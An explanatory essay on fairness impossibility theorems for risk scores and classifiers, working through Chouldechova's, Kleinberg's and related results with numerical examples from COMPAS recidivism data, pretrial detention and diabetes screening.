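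Chouldechova suggests that equalising both error rates may be preferable in some cases, and notes that setting different thresholds for the two groups could achieve this. A flag would then mean something different for each group, since 70% of flagged Black defendants would reoffend, compared with 59% of flagged white defendants. Northpointe would presumably have called that biased against white defendants.

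Barenstein's correction of ProPublica's file makes the conflict slightly worse, because it lowers the odds of reoffending by a larger proportion for white defendants than for Black defendants. A classifier with equal PPVs and equal FNRs would have an FPR 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants in the published file, and 1.73 times as high in the corrected file.

### How much a small tolerance helps

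Exact equality is a strict requirement, and no audit could confirm it. Chouldechova therefore also calculated which error rates are possible if the PPV for Black defendants may differ from the 0.591 for white defendants by up to 0.05, 0.1 or 0.125. She found that even small tolerances allow a wide range of error rates. The table shows what each tolerance would allow if the FNR for Black defendants had to match the 48% for white defendants.

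| PPV for Black defendants | Difference from white PPV | FPR for Black defendants | Gap in FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59.1% | 0 | 38.3% | 14.8 points |
| 64.1% | 5 points | 31.0% | 7.5 points |
| 69.1% | 10 points | 24.7% | 1.3 points |
| 70.2% | 11.1 points | 23.5% | 0 |

If the two groups' PPVs differ by 5 points, only slightly more than in ProPublica's counts, the required FPR gap is half what it would be under exact predictive parity. It is debatable whether a 10-point difference in PPV still counts as approximate parity.

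Bell and colleagues take this idea further. They argue that practitioners rarely need exact equality, and that a difference in FPR of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the use. They map which combinations of error rates keep every difference within the chosen tolerance. With a small tolerance and a moderate difference in base rates, they find many possible models that nearly equalise the FPR, FNR and PPV together, and they report finding such models in experiments on five real datasets. Such models were easier to find when the programme could flag only a few people, as when a lender has a fixed number of loans to give out.

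For example, suppose the tolerance is 5 percentage points on every rate in the invented groups. A classifier flags 500 people correctly and 100 wrongly in group A, and 330 correctly and 70 wrongly in group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 50% | 55% | 5 points |
| FPR | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| PPV | 83.3% | 82.5% | 0.8 points |

All three criteria hold within the tolerance, despite a 20-point difference in base rates. But an innocent person in group A is twice as likely to be flagged as one in group B. The three ratios must still multiply to 7/3, and most of the disparity is in the FPR, where both rates are so low that one can be double the other and stay within the tolerance. With a TPR of around 70% and an FPR of 20% to 25%, the same tolerance is too small for all three criteria to hold. If the classifier flags 70% of the cases and 25% of the others in group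 A, and 75% and 20% in group B, the PPVs are 74% and 62%.

This also suggests why approximate fairness is easier to achieve in a small programme. When a classifier flags very few people, the TPR and FPR are close to zero in every group, so the differences between groups are also close to zero. The Los Angeles programme, for instance, would have met almost any absolute tolerance on its FNR. Bell and colleagues are right that the theorem does not rule out useful compromises, but an auditor who accepts a tolerance in percentage points should also check the ratios between the groups' rates.

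Their analysis of overall accuracy allows another exception, which they do not list among the special cases. The base rate affects accuracy only by setting how much weight each error rate gets, so if the FNR and FPR are both 25%, accuracy is 75% at any base rate. An imperfect classifier can therefore satisfy both equalized odds and equal accuracy exactly, even if base rates differ, as long as its FNR equals its FPR, but no such compromise exists for the PPV.

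### When base rates respond to the classifier

Everything so far assumes that the classifier cannot change the base rate. Penn and Patty drop that assumption in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026). In their model, people decide whether to obey a rule, knowing that an algorithm will later judge them from imperfect evidence. Here Y = 1 means obeying the rule, and a flag is the favourable decision, such as being spared a tax audit.

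Obeying has a cost, which varies from person to person and is negative for people who would rather obey anyway. The favourable decision is worth an amount r, which Penn and Patty call the stakes. People who obey receive it with probability TPR, and people who do not receive it with probability FPR. A person therefore obeys if

cost ≤ r × (TPR − FPR).

The base rate in a group is the share of its members whose costs fall below this cutoff, so it depends on the classifier and the stakes. If the groups' error rates are equal, changing the stakes for one group can make its base rate equal the other's. The two groups then have the same error rates, the same base rate and, by the identity, the same PPV. Penn and Patty prove that some combination of classifier and stakes achieves this for any two groups in their model, while keeping obedience at least as common in each group as it would be with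 no classifier.

This is consistent with Chouldechova's result because it relies on the exception for equal base rates, but the same decision may have to carry different consequences in different groups. Suppose the TPR is 70% and the FPR 20% in both groups, and a favourable decision is worth 2 to everyone. Obeying raises the chance of that decision by 50 percentage points, which is worth 1, so people obey if it costs them less than 1. Suppose also that the cost of obeying is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 in group X and 1 in group Y. Then 84% of group X and 50% of group Y obey, and the PPVs are 95% and 78%. To bring group Y up to 84%, the favourable decision would have to be worth 4 to its members, twice as much as to members of group X.

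Unequal stakes are unavoidable when obeying is costlier for one group all the way up the scale, as it is here. In other cases, there is a level of cost below which the same share of each group falls, and equal stakes can work. Penn and Patty give three examples:

| Average cost (standard deviation) in X and Y | Obey with no incentive | Stakes that equalise the base rates | Obey afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
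| 0 (1) and 1 (1) | 50% and 16% | Higher for Y | 50% in both |
| 0 (2) and 1 (1) | 50% and 16% | Equal and positive | 84% in both |
| 0 (2) and −1 (1) | 50% and 84% | Equal but negative | 16% in both |

The middle example has equal error rates, equal PPVs and equal stakes, and it increases obedience in both groups. In the last example, equal stakes work only if the authority penalises people it judges to have obeyed, which makes the groups equal by reducing obedience in both. Penn and Patty say this violates a separate requirement that classification should not discourage good behaviour.

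Penn and Patty compare unequal stakes to means-tested benefits and to fines that rise with income. The comparison is only partly convincing, because an income-based fine depends on a person's own means, while the stakes in this model depend on the person's group. A larger fine for one ethnic group than for another after the same finding would be very hard to defend. Setting the right stakes also requires knowing how costs are distributed in each group, and they acknowledge that private costs may be unobservable.

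The model suits ongoing choices, such as paying taxes or following safety regulations. Penn and Patty exclude behaviour that is fixed or already past, such as a medical condition or a criminal record. COMPAS also fits the model poorly because it scores defendants before they have had the chance to reoffend, whereas in the model people act first and the algorithm judges the evidence afterwards. A defendant who stays out of trouble after release cannot improve the score that a judge has already seen.

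Where the model does fit, it gives a reason to measure the base rates again after any change to the classifier. Suppose a tax office equalises its error rates by making some decisions at random, and the difference between the TPR and the FPR falls from 50 to 25 points. With stakes of 2, the incentive to obey halves, and the share who obey in group Y of the worked example would fall from 50% to 31%. A forecast of the PPV based on the old base rate would be too high.

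## Calibrated scores and equal error rates at a threshold

Calibration and equal error rates at a single threshold can both hold. People often quote Chouldechova's result as "calibration and equal error rates cannot both hold", but her proof does not show this. The identity in it contains the PPV, so it concerns predictive parity, not calibration. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) remark that readers took the early theorems as evidence that the two were incompatible altogether, and prove that they are not.

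It is understandable that people confuse calibration with predictive parity, since COMPAS came close to satisfying both. The word "calibration" also has more than one meaning. In Chouldechova's sense, it only requires that people with the same score have the event equally often in every group, so a COMPAS score of 7 can satisfy it without being a probability. Calibration within groups also requires the score to equal that frequency, so that 60% of the people scored 0.6 in each group have the event. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, complain that writers misreport the theorems because "calibration" and "equalized odds" each refer to several different conditions.

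### A calibrated score that fails predictive parity

Chouldechova notes that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a threshold. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the event, so it depends on how many of them have each score. If one group's flagged people cluster at higher scores, that group has a higher PPV, even if each score corresponds to the same event frequency in both groups.

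Suppose a model gives the members of groups A and B these scores:

| Score | Group A: people | With the event | Group B: people | With the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 800 | 640 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 700 | 420 |
| 0.3 | 950 | 285 | 250 | 75 |
| 0.1 | 150 | 15 | 1,050 | 105 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 600 |

The score is calibrated within both groups, and the base rates are still 50% and 30%. The results at three thresholds are:

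| Threshold | TPR, A | TPR, B | FPR, A | FPR, B | PPV, A | PPV, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98.5% | 82.5% | 86.5% | 32.5% | 53% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 70% | 20% | 20% | 78% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 64% | 0% | 16% | 0% | 80% | – |

At a threshold of 0.5, equalized odds holds exactly but predictive parity fails by 18 points. At 0.2, the PPVs almost match but the error rates are far apart. This is the conflict Chouldechova proved, though the score is equally well calibrated at both thresholds.

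The example doesn't depend on group B having nobody who scores 0.8. Suppose the top two scores are instead 0.8 and 0.55. In group A, 820 people score 0.8 and 80 score 0.55, and in group B, 140 score 0.8 and 560 score 0.55. Every score then occurs in both groups, and the error rates at a threshold of 0.5 are the same as before.

When a score has only two values, calibration implies predictive parity. Everyone above the threshold has the same score, so the PPV is the event frequency at that score, which calibration makes equal across groups. Calibration also makes the event frequency at the lower score equal across groups, so the negative predictive values are equal too. For a yes-or-no classifier, the popular version of Chouldechova's result is therefore nearly right, apart from the exceptions to her identity.

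### When a calibrated score can equalise the error rates

Reich and Vijaykumar worked out exactly when this is possible. Suppose the decision-maker flags everyone who scores at least c. Some calibrated score produces a given classifier at that cutoff if and only if, in every group,

PPV ≥ c and false omission rate < c.

The condition is necessary because calibration makes the PPV equal to the average score of the flagged people, who all score at least c. Likewise, the false omission rate equals the average score of the unflagged people, who all score below c. The condition is also sufficient. If we give each flagged person their group's PPV as a score, and each unflagged person their group's false omission rate, the score is calibrated within both groups and the cutoff c reproduces the classifier.

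For the error rates of 70% and 20%, the PPVs are 78% and 60% and the false omission rates are 27% and 14%. A calibrated score can therefore produce these error rates at any cutoff above 27% and up to 60%. It cannot do so at a cutoff of 20%, because all the unflagged people in group A would have to score below 20%, but 27% of them have the event.

*Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) gives a small example of the two-score construction. In one group 40 of 50 people have the event, and in the other 10 of 50 do. The classifier flags everyone who has the event, plus 2 people without it in the first group and 8 in the second, so the TPR is 100% and the FPR is 20% in both. Flagged people get a score of 40/42 in the first group and 10/18 in the second, and everyone else gets zero. The score is calibrated, but it is hardly a useful risk score, because it doesn't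 distinguish between flagged people in the same group and anyone who sees a positive score can tell which group the person belongs to.

The four-score example is also unusual in that group A has more people than group B at 0.8 and 0.3, while group B has more at 0.6 and 0.1. If the ratio of group A's numbers to group B's rose steadily with the score, as would be more natural, a calibrated score could not equalise the error rates at any threshold that flags some people and not others. Under calibration, the same fraction of each group has the event at a given score, so the ratio also rises with the score among people who have the event, and group A must have the higher TPR. The same argument applies to people without the event, so group A must also have the higher FPR.

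*Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* finds that, under distributional assumptions about the scores, calibration conflicts with equality of even one error rate. It also derives lower bounds on the disparities, and these bounds depend on how much the groups' outcome rates differ. This probably explains why the popular version of Chouldechova's result seems true in practice, as it did for COMPAS.

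Reich and Vijaykumar nevertheless report that they could eliminate the disparities in COMPAS's error rates and keep the scores calibrated by altering the scores before applying the cutoff. They acknowledge that positive and negative predictive values must then differ between groups, as Chouldechova's identity implies, and that some people are classified differently than they would be under the most accurate score. The method also works for only one cutoff, so a second court that used the same scores with a different cutoff could find large gaps in error rates.

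### The theorem that does cover scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a conflict that involves calibration itself. Their theorem has no threshold, and it replaces the error rates with average scores. It concerns three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** In each group, a share s of the people with score s have the event.
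- **Balance for the positive class.** People who have the event get the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People who do not have the event get the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. To prove this, let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of its members who have the event, and x the average score of those who do not.

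1. By calibration, the scores of the people in any one score band add up to the number of them who have the event. The 700 people in group B who score 0.6, for example, have a total score of 420, and 420 of them have the event.
2. Adding up the bands, the average score in the whole group equals the base rate: (1 − p)x + py = p.
3. Rearranging gives (1 − p)x = p(1 − y).
4. The two balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. If y is less than 1, then x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p), so both groups have the same odds of the event and the same base rate.
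5. If y = 1, then x = 0. Everyone who has the event scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

In the example, the balance conditions fail by a wide margin:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people with the event (y) | 0.635 | 0.475 |
| Average score of people without it (x) | 0.365 | 0.225 |
| (1 − p)x + py | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Error rates can be equal at 0.5 despite these gaps in average score because an average score reflects the error rates at every threshold. The average score of people with the event equals their TPR averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The two groups have the same TPR at thresholds between 0.3 and 0.6, but their TPRs differ by 16 points between 0.1 and 0.3 and by 64 points between 0.6 and 0.8. Weighting each gap by the width of its range gives 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, the difference between the average scores of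 0.635 and 0.475. If the error rates were equal at every threshold, these average scores would be equal too. So when base rates differ, an imperfect score that is calibrated within groups must have unequal error rates at some threshold, though not necessarily at the one in use.

The theorem applies to scores from any source, including human judgement, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out. When base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score always satisfies the three conditions, but such a score is useless for telling people apart. The proof requires the stronger form of calibration because it adds scores together as probabilities. To apply it to a score like COMPAS, an analyst would first replace each score from 1 to 10 with the frequency of reoffending at that score, assuming this frequency is the same in both groups.

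Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. If the conditions nearly hold, the base rates must be nearly equal or the prediction nearly perfect. Matsui Smola and Smola give a more explicit relation, which for a score calibrated within groups becomes

gap in base rates × (x + 1 − y in group A) = p_B × gap in y + (1 − p_B) × gap in x.

Here p_B is group B's base rate, and each gap is group A's figure minus group B's. In the example, both sides equal 0.146. If both gaps in average scores were only 0.02, x + 1 − y in group A could be at most 0.1. People with the event would have to score about 0.95 on average and people without it about 0.05. That is a much wider separation than this literature describes for any score that predicts reoffending.

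### Keeping one kind of error equal

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) asked in *On Fairness and Calibration* whether a calibrated score could satisfy at least one of the balance conditions. They call x the generalised false positive rate and 1 − y the generalised false negative rate. For a yes-or-no classifier, these are the ordinary error rates.

The third step of the proof above shows that 1 − y = x(1 − p)/p, so the ratio between the two rates, x and 1 − y, depends only on the base rate p. On a graph with the two rates as axes, the calibrated scores for each group lie on a straight line through the origin whose slope depends on the group's base rate. The lines for two groups with different base rates meet only at the origin, where prediction is perfect. But one can often find a point on each line with the same x, or the same 1 − y.

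The price is that one group gets a worse score. Suppose a better model than the one above has x = 0.20 in group A and x = 0.15 in group B, and nobody can improve it. To match the two, someone has to raise x in group B. Pleiss and colleagues do this by choosing some members of the group at random and replacing their scores with the group's base rate, 0.3. The score stays calibrated, because about 30% of the people chosen at random have the event. The share to replace is

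(0.20 − 0.15) / (0.30 − 0.15) = 1/3,

where 0.30 is what x would be if everyone in group B had the base rate as their score.

| | Group A | Group B, before | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised false positive rate (x) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Generalised false negative rate (1 − y) | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

A third of group B now have scores that use none of the model's information about them. The gap in the generalised false negative rate has also grown, from 0.15 to 0.27. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other calibrated solution has lower error rates if the original scores cannot be improved. A less arbitrary method might spread the added error more evenly within group B, but it could not reduce its total. Pleiss and colleagues also prove that equalising a second, different combination of the two rates as well would again require perfect prediction.

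Sometimes even one error rate cannot be made equal across groups while the scores stay calibrated. In the four-score example, the generalised false positive rate x is 0.365 in group A, but group B's cannot exceed 0.30 if its score is calibrated. The generalised false negative rates cannot be matched either, because group A's would have to rise to group B's 0.525 and its maximum is 0.50.

Pleiss and colleagues tried their method on three datasets:

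| Prediction and groups | What they tried to equalise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000, women and men | Generalised false negative rate | Possible, but it widened the gap in false positives |
| Heart condition, middle-aged adults and seniors | A weighted cost, with false negatives counting three times as much as false positives | Possible with little change, because the costs were already close |
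| Reoffending (COMPAS), Black and white defendants | Generalised false positive rate | Impossible without improving the original scores |

In the COMPAS data, matching the error rate for Black defendants would have required a score for white defendants that was worse than assigning each of them their group's base rate. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that calibration is completely incompatible with error-rate constraints in this case. Reich and Vijaykumar, also using COMPAS, report a calibrated score with equal error rates. Both findings can be correct because Pleiss and colleagues equalise average scores, while Reich and Vijaykumar equalise error rates at one cutoff. Equality at the cutoff seems more relevant to a court that detains everyone above a fixed score. The averages matter more if judges respond to the score itself, for instance by setting higher bail for higher scores.

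### Weakening calibration

Another way out would be to ask for less than calibration. The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. A score that overstates the risk by 10 points in both groups passes this test, although it is not calibrated within either. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, give an example with three people in each group:

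| | People with the event | Score given to everyone in the group | Excess over the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 2 of 3 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| The other | 1 of 3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

They prove that base rate tracking still conflicts with the two balance conditions unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The earlier formula for the gap in flagged shares gives a quick proof, because the same algebra works for average scores:

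gap in average scores = (y − x) × gap in base rates.

Base rate tracking makes the two gaps equal. If they are not zero, y − x must be 1, which is possible only if y = 1 and x = 0. Stewart and colleagues also tried a version that uses ratios instead of differences, requiring each group's average score to be the same multiple of its base rate, but it fails in the same way.

McNamara had proved essentially the same theorem in 2019. He called the condition "non-equalized outcomes" and took it to describe a model that reproduces the difference between groups in its training data, whereas Stewart and colleagues present it as a possible requirement of fairness.

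Nielsen and Stewart did find a weaker criterion that works, spanning, which requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores given to its members. If a quarter of a group have the event and everyone in it scores above 0.25, the score fails spanning, and the group can fairly complain that it exaggerates their risk.

Suppose two groups have three people each. One person in the first group has the event, and two people in the second do. Everyone with the event scores 2/3 and everyone else scores 1/3. The average scores match within each outcome, and the base rates of 1/3 and 2/3 are at the ends of the range of scores. But the score is far from calibrated, since everyone who scores 2/3 has the event.

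Nielsen and Stewart concede that spanning is weak on its own and do not claim that it is sufficient for fairness. It is so weak that any score passes if it gives at least one person in each group a 0 and another a 1, however badly it treats everyone else. Spanning shows that the impossibility depends on how much of calibration one keeps, but it would be a poor replacement for calibration in an audit.

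### From particular conflicts to any checklist

Each of these theorems concerns a particular combination of criteria. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if the data can take infinitely many values, no finite checklist of criteria, however long or well chosen, can certify that a model is fair. They call this the Pokémon theorem.

Many criteria compare the average of some quantity in two groups, such as the share flagged. Two groups can have the same average age even though the ages are more spread out in one of them. An auditor can also check the spread, but the distributions could still differ in some other way. Matsui Smola and Smola represent the whole difference between the groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion measures how far the arrow extends in one direction. If the groups satisfy every criterion on the auditor's list, the arrow is at right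 angles to all of those directions. But as long as the groups differ at all, the arrow has some length, so its own direction supplies another criterion, which the groups fail.

This holds even when base rates are equal, one of the exceptions to the older theorems. It also uses a very broad notion of unfairness, so the criterion that fails may concern a difference no one has reason to care about. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether the difference matters depends on the application. A finite checklist also works when there are only finitely many values to check. COMPAS has ten possible scores, so error rates that matched at all nine thresholds between them would match at every possible threshold.

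In their experiments, a few well-chosen criteria captured most of the measured difference between groups. With two criteria, 10% of the difference remained in the COMPAS data, 12% in a census dataset on income, and 30% in a larger one from California.

The link to the older theorems comes from asking what an infinite checklist would have to contain. For a score, Matsui Smola and Smola describe three such lists:

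- **Independence** requires equal flagged shares at every threshold.
- **Separation** requires equal error rates at every threshold.
- **Sufficiency** requires equal event frequencies at every score, which is calibration in Chouldechova's sense.

A score can satisfy any one of them. When base rates differ, combining two of them leaves very little:

| Combination | Scores that satisfy both | Reason |
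|---|---|---|
| Independence and separation | Only scores that carry no information about the outcome | A gap in base rates produces a gap in flagged shares at any threshold where TPR and FPR differ |
| Separation and sufficiency | Only scores that identify the outcome perfectly | Replacing each score with its event frequency gives a score that is calibrated within groups and balanced, so Kleinberg's theorem applies |
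| Independence and sufficiency | None | The same scores with the same event frequencies would produce the same base rate |

Separation is stronger than Kleinberg's balance conditions, which compare only average scores, and sufficiency is weaker than calibration within groups. Matsui Smola and Smola also recover Kleinberg's theorem in its original form, the version with base rate tracking, and Chouldechova's result with its exceptions. Earlier researchers had identified the conflicts between these pairs, so the main new contribution is to show that the conflicts have a common source.

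They also show how the conflict builds up as a checklist grows. If a score is calibrated within groups and satisfies the best m criteria for separation, its average distance from the true outcome in each group is at most

1 / (√(m + 1) × gap in base rates).

With a 20-point gap in base rates, m would have to be at least 2,499 for this formula to guarantee an average error of 0.1 or less. Matsui Smola and Smola say that the result describes a rate of convergence and does not certify any particular score. An auditor who checks only a handful of thresholds learns almost nothing from the result about the score's accuracy.

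## Deciding which criterion gives way

When base rates differ, a classifier that makes false positives cannot have both equal error rates and equal positive predictive values, so someone has to choose between them. In practice, this mostly means choosing thresholds. A single threshold treats people with the same estimated risk alike, but it usually leaves the error rates unequal. Equalizing them usually requires a separate threshold for each group. People who defend equal error rates tend to base their case on what happens to people who are misclassified, while people who defend a single threshold base theirs on what the decision-maker could know at the time.

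### From error rates to sentences

After proving that the criteria conflict, Chouldechova asked what unequal error rates would do to defendants. In her model of sentencing, the guidelines for an offence set a minimum and a maximum penalty. The court gives the maximum to everyone the score flags and the minimum to everyone else. (Equation 3.1 of her preprint prints the two penalties the wrong way round, but her proof has them right.)

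Take the members of one group who do not reoffend. A share of them equal to the FPR get the maximum and the rest get the minimum, so their average penalty is

FPR × maximum + (1 − FPR) × minimum = minimum + FPR × (maximum − minimum).

Subtracting one group's average from the other's removes the minimum and leaves

gap in average penalty = (maximum − minimum) × gap in FPR.

The same steps work for reoffenders, with the TPR in place of the FPR. Suppose the penalties run from no jail to 12 months. At ProPublica's error rates, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve 5.4 months on average, compared with 2.8 for their white counterparts. Among reoffenders, the averages would be 8.6 months for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. Black defendants would therefore serve longer on average than white defendants with the same outcome.

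Chouldechova also simulated sentences for the Broward County defendants. She matched each person's charge to a range in Pennsylvania's sentencing guidelines and gave everyone the same prior record score, because the data had too little detail to score their records properly. She tried the all-or-nothing rule and a second rule under which the sentence rises steadily with the COMPAS score. Under both rules, Black defendants got longer sentences on average than white defendants, among both reoffenders and non-reoffenders. The exception was the most serious charge level, where there were few defendants and the differences were not statistically significant. Since the second rule has no threshold, the choice of threshold cannot fully explain the gap in sentences.

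Black defendants in Broward had longer criminal records, which courts may take into account, but this doesn't fully explain why they were wrongly flagged more often. When Chouldechova adjusted for record, age, sex and charge, the odds ratio for wrongful flags fell from 2.6 to 1.72. False positive rates also differed between Black and white defendants with similar numbers of previous offences, including those charged only with misdemeanours.

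Northpointe's objection is harder to answer, since no court can know at sentencing who will reoffend. Chouldechova's formula shows whom a policy harms, which a legislature could reasonably want to know, but it does not show that the court treated any defendant differently because of race.

### Error rates as a sign of something wrong

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that the two sides of the COMPAS dispute measured different kinds of things. Predictive parity concerns belief, because it bears on how confident a judge should be that a flagged defendant will reoffend. Error rates relate more closely to action, which is what fairness usually concerns.

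She favours the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which reflects how someone weighs needless detention against mistaken release. In ProPublica's figures, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants but only half the false negative rate for white defendants. A court that chose those ratios on purpose would be treating needless detention as less serious for Black defendants than for white defendants.

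Unequal ratios can arise without anyone choosing them, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman accepts that the ratio also depends on the base rate, so weighing errors equally does not guarantee equal ratios. She therefore treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness rather than as unfairness itself, since the data may be biased or the tool may be compounding an earlier injustice. The encyclopedia attributes a similar view to Babic and Johnson King (2025), who hold that fairness requires equal care for each group and that unequal ratios are prima facie evidence that this care is missing.

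Hellman's preferred remedy is to make the score more accurate, which may mean letting the model use race. If unstable housing predicts reoffending among white defendants but not Black defendants, a model given each defendant's race can use housing only when scoring white defendants. She argues that American law allows more of this than most designers assume.

Hellman's distinction between belief and action is hard to maintain. In *Fairness in machine learning*, the philosopher Robert Long imagines that a score of 8 means an 80% risk for white defendants and a 60% risk for Black defendants, and that a court detains everyone who scores 8 or more. The court would unknowingly detain Black defendants at a lower risk than white defendants, so the faulty belief it formed from the score would make its decisions faulty too. This objection seems right, but it doesn't undermine her case for treating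 unequal error rates as a warning.

The philosopher D. G. Grant makes a bolder claim, that fair procedure requires a version of equalized odds. The claim responds to a problem Grant calls "evidentiary unfairness". As the encyclopedia describes it, people from disadvantaged groups tend to have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. Someone in a poor neighbourhood who would repay a loan, or stay out of trouble on bail, has more difficulty showing it than an equally reliable person elsewhere. This disadvantage is visible when we compare people with the same true outcome, but not when we compare people with the same score, because the missing evidence has already affected the score.

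Defenders of a single threshold can answer that a court has to act on the evidence it has, and that any two defendants with the same evidence against them would get the same decision. That clears the judge of favouritism, but a procedure can be worse for some people than for others even when the person running it is not at fault.

### The case for a single threshold

Corbett-Davies and colleagues treat detention before trial as a balance between preventing violent crime and the cost of locking people up. Let p be the probability that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, given everything the court knows. Let c be the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. If c is 0.2, preventing one violent crime is worth five detentions. The expected gain from detaining someone is then

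p − c.

The gain is positive when p is above c and negative when p is below it. The best unconstrained rule therefore detains everyone whose risk is above c and releases everyone else. The comparison does not depend on race, so the threshold is the same for everyone.

Under predictive equality, the best rule generally sets a different risk threshold for each group. Suppose a rule satisfies predictive equality but detains some low-risk members of a group while releasing higher-risk ones. The court could release 10 detainees in that group with a 10% risk, 9 of whom would have committed no violent crime, and detain 18 people with a 50% risk, 9 of whom would also have committed none. The number of needless detentions and the FPR stay the same, but the court detains 8 more people and prevents 8 more violent crimes on average, for a gain of 8 × (1 − c). The same exchange improves any rule that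 detains lower-risk people while releasing higher-risk members of the same group, so the best rule must have a threshold within each group. The thresholds coincide only if the groups' risk distributions happen to give equal FPRs at a single cutoff, which is unlikely.

To measure this tradeoff, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used ProPublica's Broward data on 3,377 Black and white defendants. They trained their own model, without using race, to predict a violent arrest within two years, and required every rule to detain 30% of defendants. "Low risk" in the table means the best single-threshold rule would have released the person.

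| Constraint | Share of detainees who are low risk | Estimated increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates (statistical parity) | 17% | 9% |
| Predictive equality | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Because the number of detainees is fixed, each low-risk person in jail takes the place of a higher-risk person who goes free. In a population the size of this dataset, enforcing predictive equality would result in about 140 such exchanges.

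The single threshold has a disadvantage too, because it detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who were not arrested for a violent crime, the figures were 32% and 14%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues leave the choice to policymakers, but they note that separate thresholds could mean releasing a Black defendant and detaining an equally risky white one. American courts would probably subject such a rule to strict scrutiny, their most demanding test for racial classifications.

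The 7% figure probably overstates the loss of safety from releasing defendants, because it counts violent arrests over two years, and most people held before trial are free again long before that. It also depends on detaining 30% of defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a court can reduce needless detention while keeping a single threshold, by gathering better data, raising the threshold for everyone, or replacing jail with supervision.

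### What the threshold should be

The theorem assumes that detention costs the same whoever is detained. Long gives a general formula for the best threshold in terms of the values of the four possible outcomes. If correct decisions cost nothing, a needless detention costs 1 and a missed reoffender costs r, the formula reduces to

threshold = 1 / (1 + r).

Chouldechova cites estimates of r from 2.6 to more than 15. The threshold would be 28% at the lowest estimate and about 6% at the highest. This one judgement about how harmful each kind of error is could therefore change the number of people in jail far more than any choice between fairness criteria.

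The same formula can justify separate thresholds. With r = 4 the threshold is 20%. If a needless detention did twice as much harm to people in one group, their threshold would rise to 33%. Long thinks there are many reasons to believe that pretrial detention is worse for Black defendants and their communities, and he accepts that this might justify treating them differently. But these thresholds depend on the harm done by mistakes, so they would equalise the false positive rates only by coincidence.

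Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects to starting from the decision-maker's goals. He argues that most definitions of bias treat it as a departure from maximising something like profit, and that researchers should instead ask how automated decisions change people's welfare across and within groups. The objection applies more strongly to a profit-seeking lender than to a court that counts the harm of detention in c. But even the court's c is a single number that doesn't show who bears the harm.

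Diabetes screening is a cleaner test of equal error rates than detention because it doesn't set the interests of the people being classified against public safety. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues modelled the risk of diabetes for about 18,000 American patients. Earlier research suggests that screening is worthwhile only for patients whose risk is above 1.5%. If that threshold is used for everyone, screening misses 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes.

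Screening white patients above a risk of 0.9% and Asian patients above 2.5% would bring both false negative rates to 0.7%. White patients with risks between 0.9% and 1.5% would then have tests that aren't worthwhile for them, and Asian patients with risks between 1.5% and 2.5% would miss tests that would probably help them. Some patients in each group would be worse off, and the only benefit would be that the rates are equal.

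The example shows that equalising an error rate can harm the people it was supposed to protect, even though a defender of equal error rates could fairly reply that a gap of under two points was never worth closing. An analyst should therefore check whose classification would change before recommending equal error rates.

Equality sometimes requires only a small loss of efficiency. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also simulated a city with a fixed budget for rides to court, where Black residents live farther from the courthouse and their rides cost more. The most efficient plan got 730 more people to court and gave about 30% of the rides to Black residents. Giving them half the rides got 710 more people to court. Many cities would accept 20 fewer appearances for that change, though the simulation concerns shares of a benefit rather than error rates.

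### Clear cases and borderline cases

A single threshold produces unequal error rates partly because base rates differ, and partly because error rates depend on people far from the threshold as well as those near it. Economists who study discrimination call this second problem infra-marginality. The marginal detainee is the least risky person the court detains, and with a single threshold that person's risk is the same in every group. But a group's FPR also depends on how many of its members have risks just above the threshold, far above it or below it.

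Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrated this with two simulated populations that had the same average risk. Under a single threshold, the population with more high-risk people had a higher detention rate and a higher false positive rate, even though the court would have treated people with equal risk alike.

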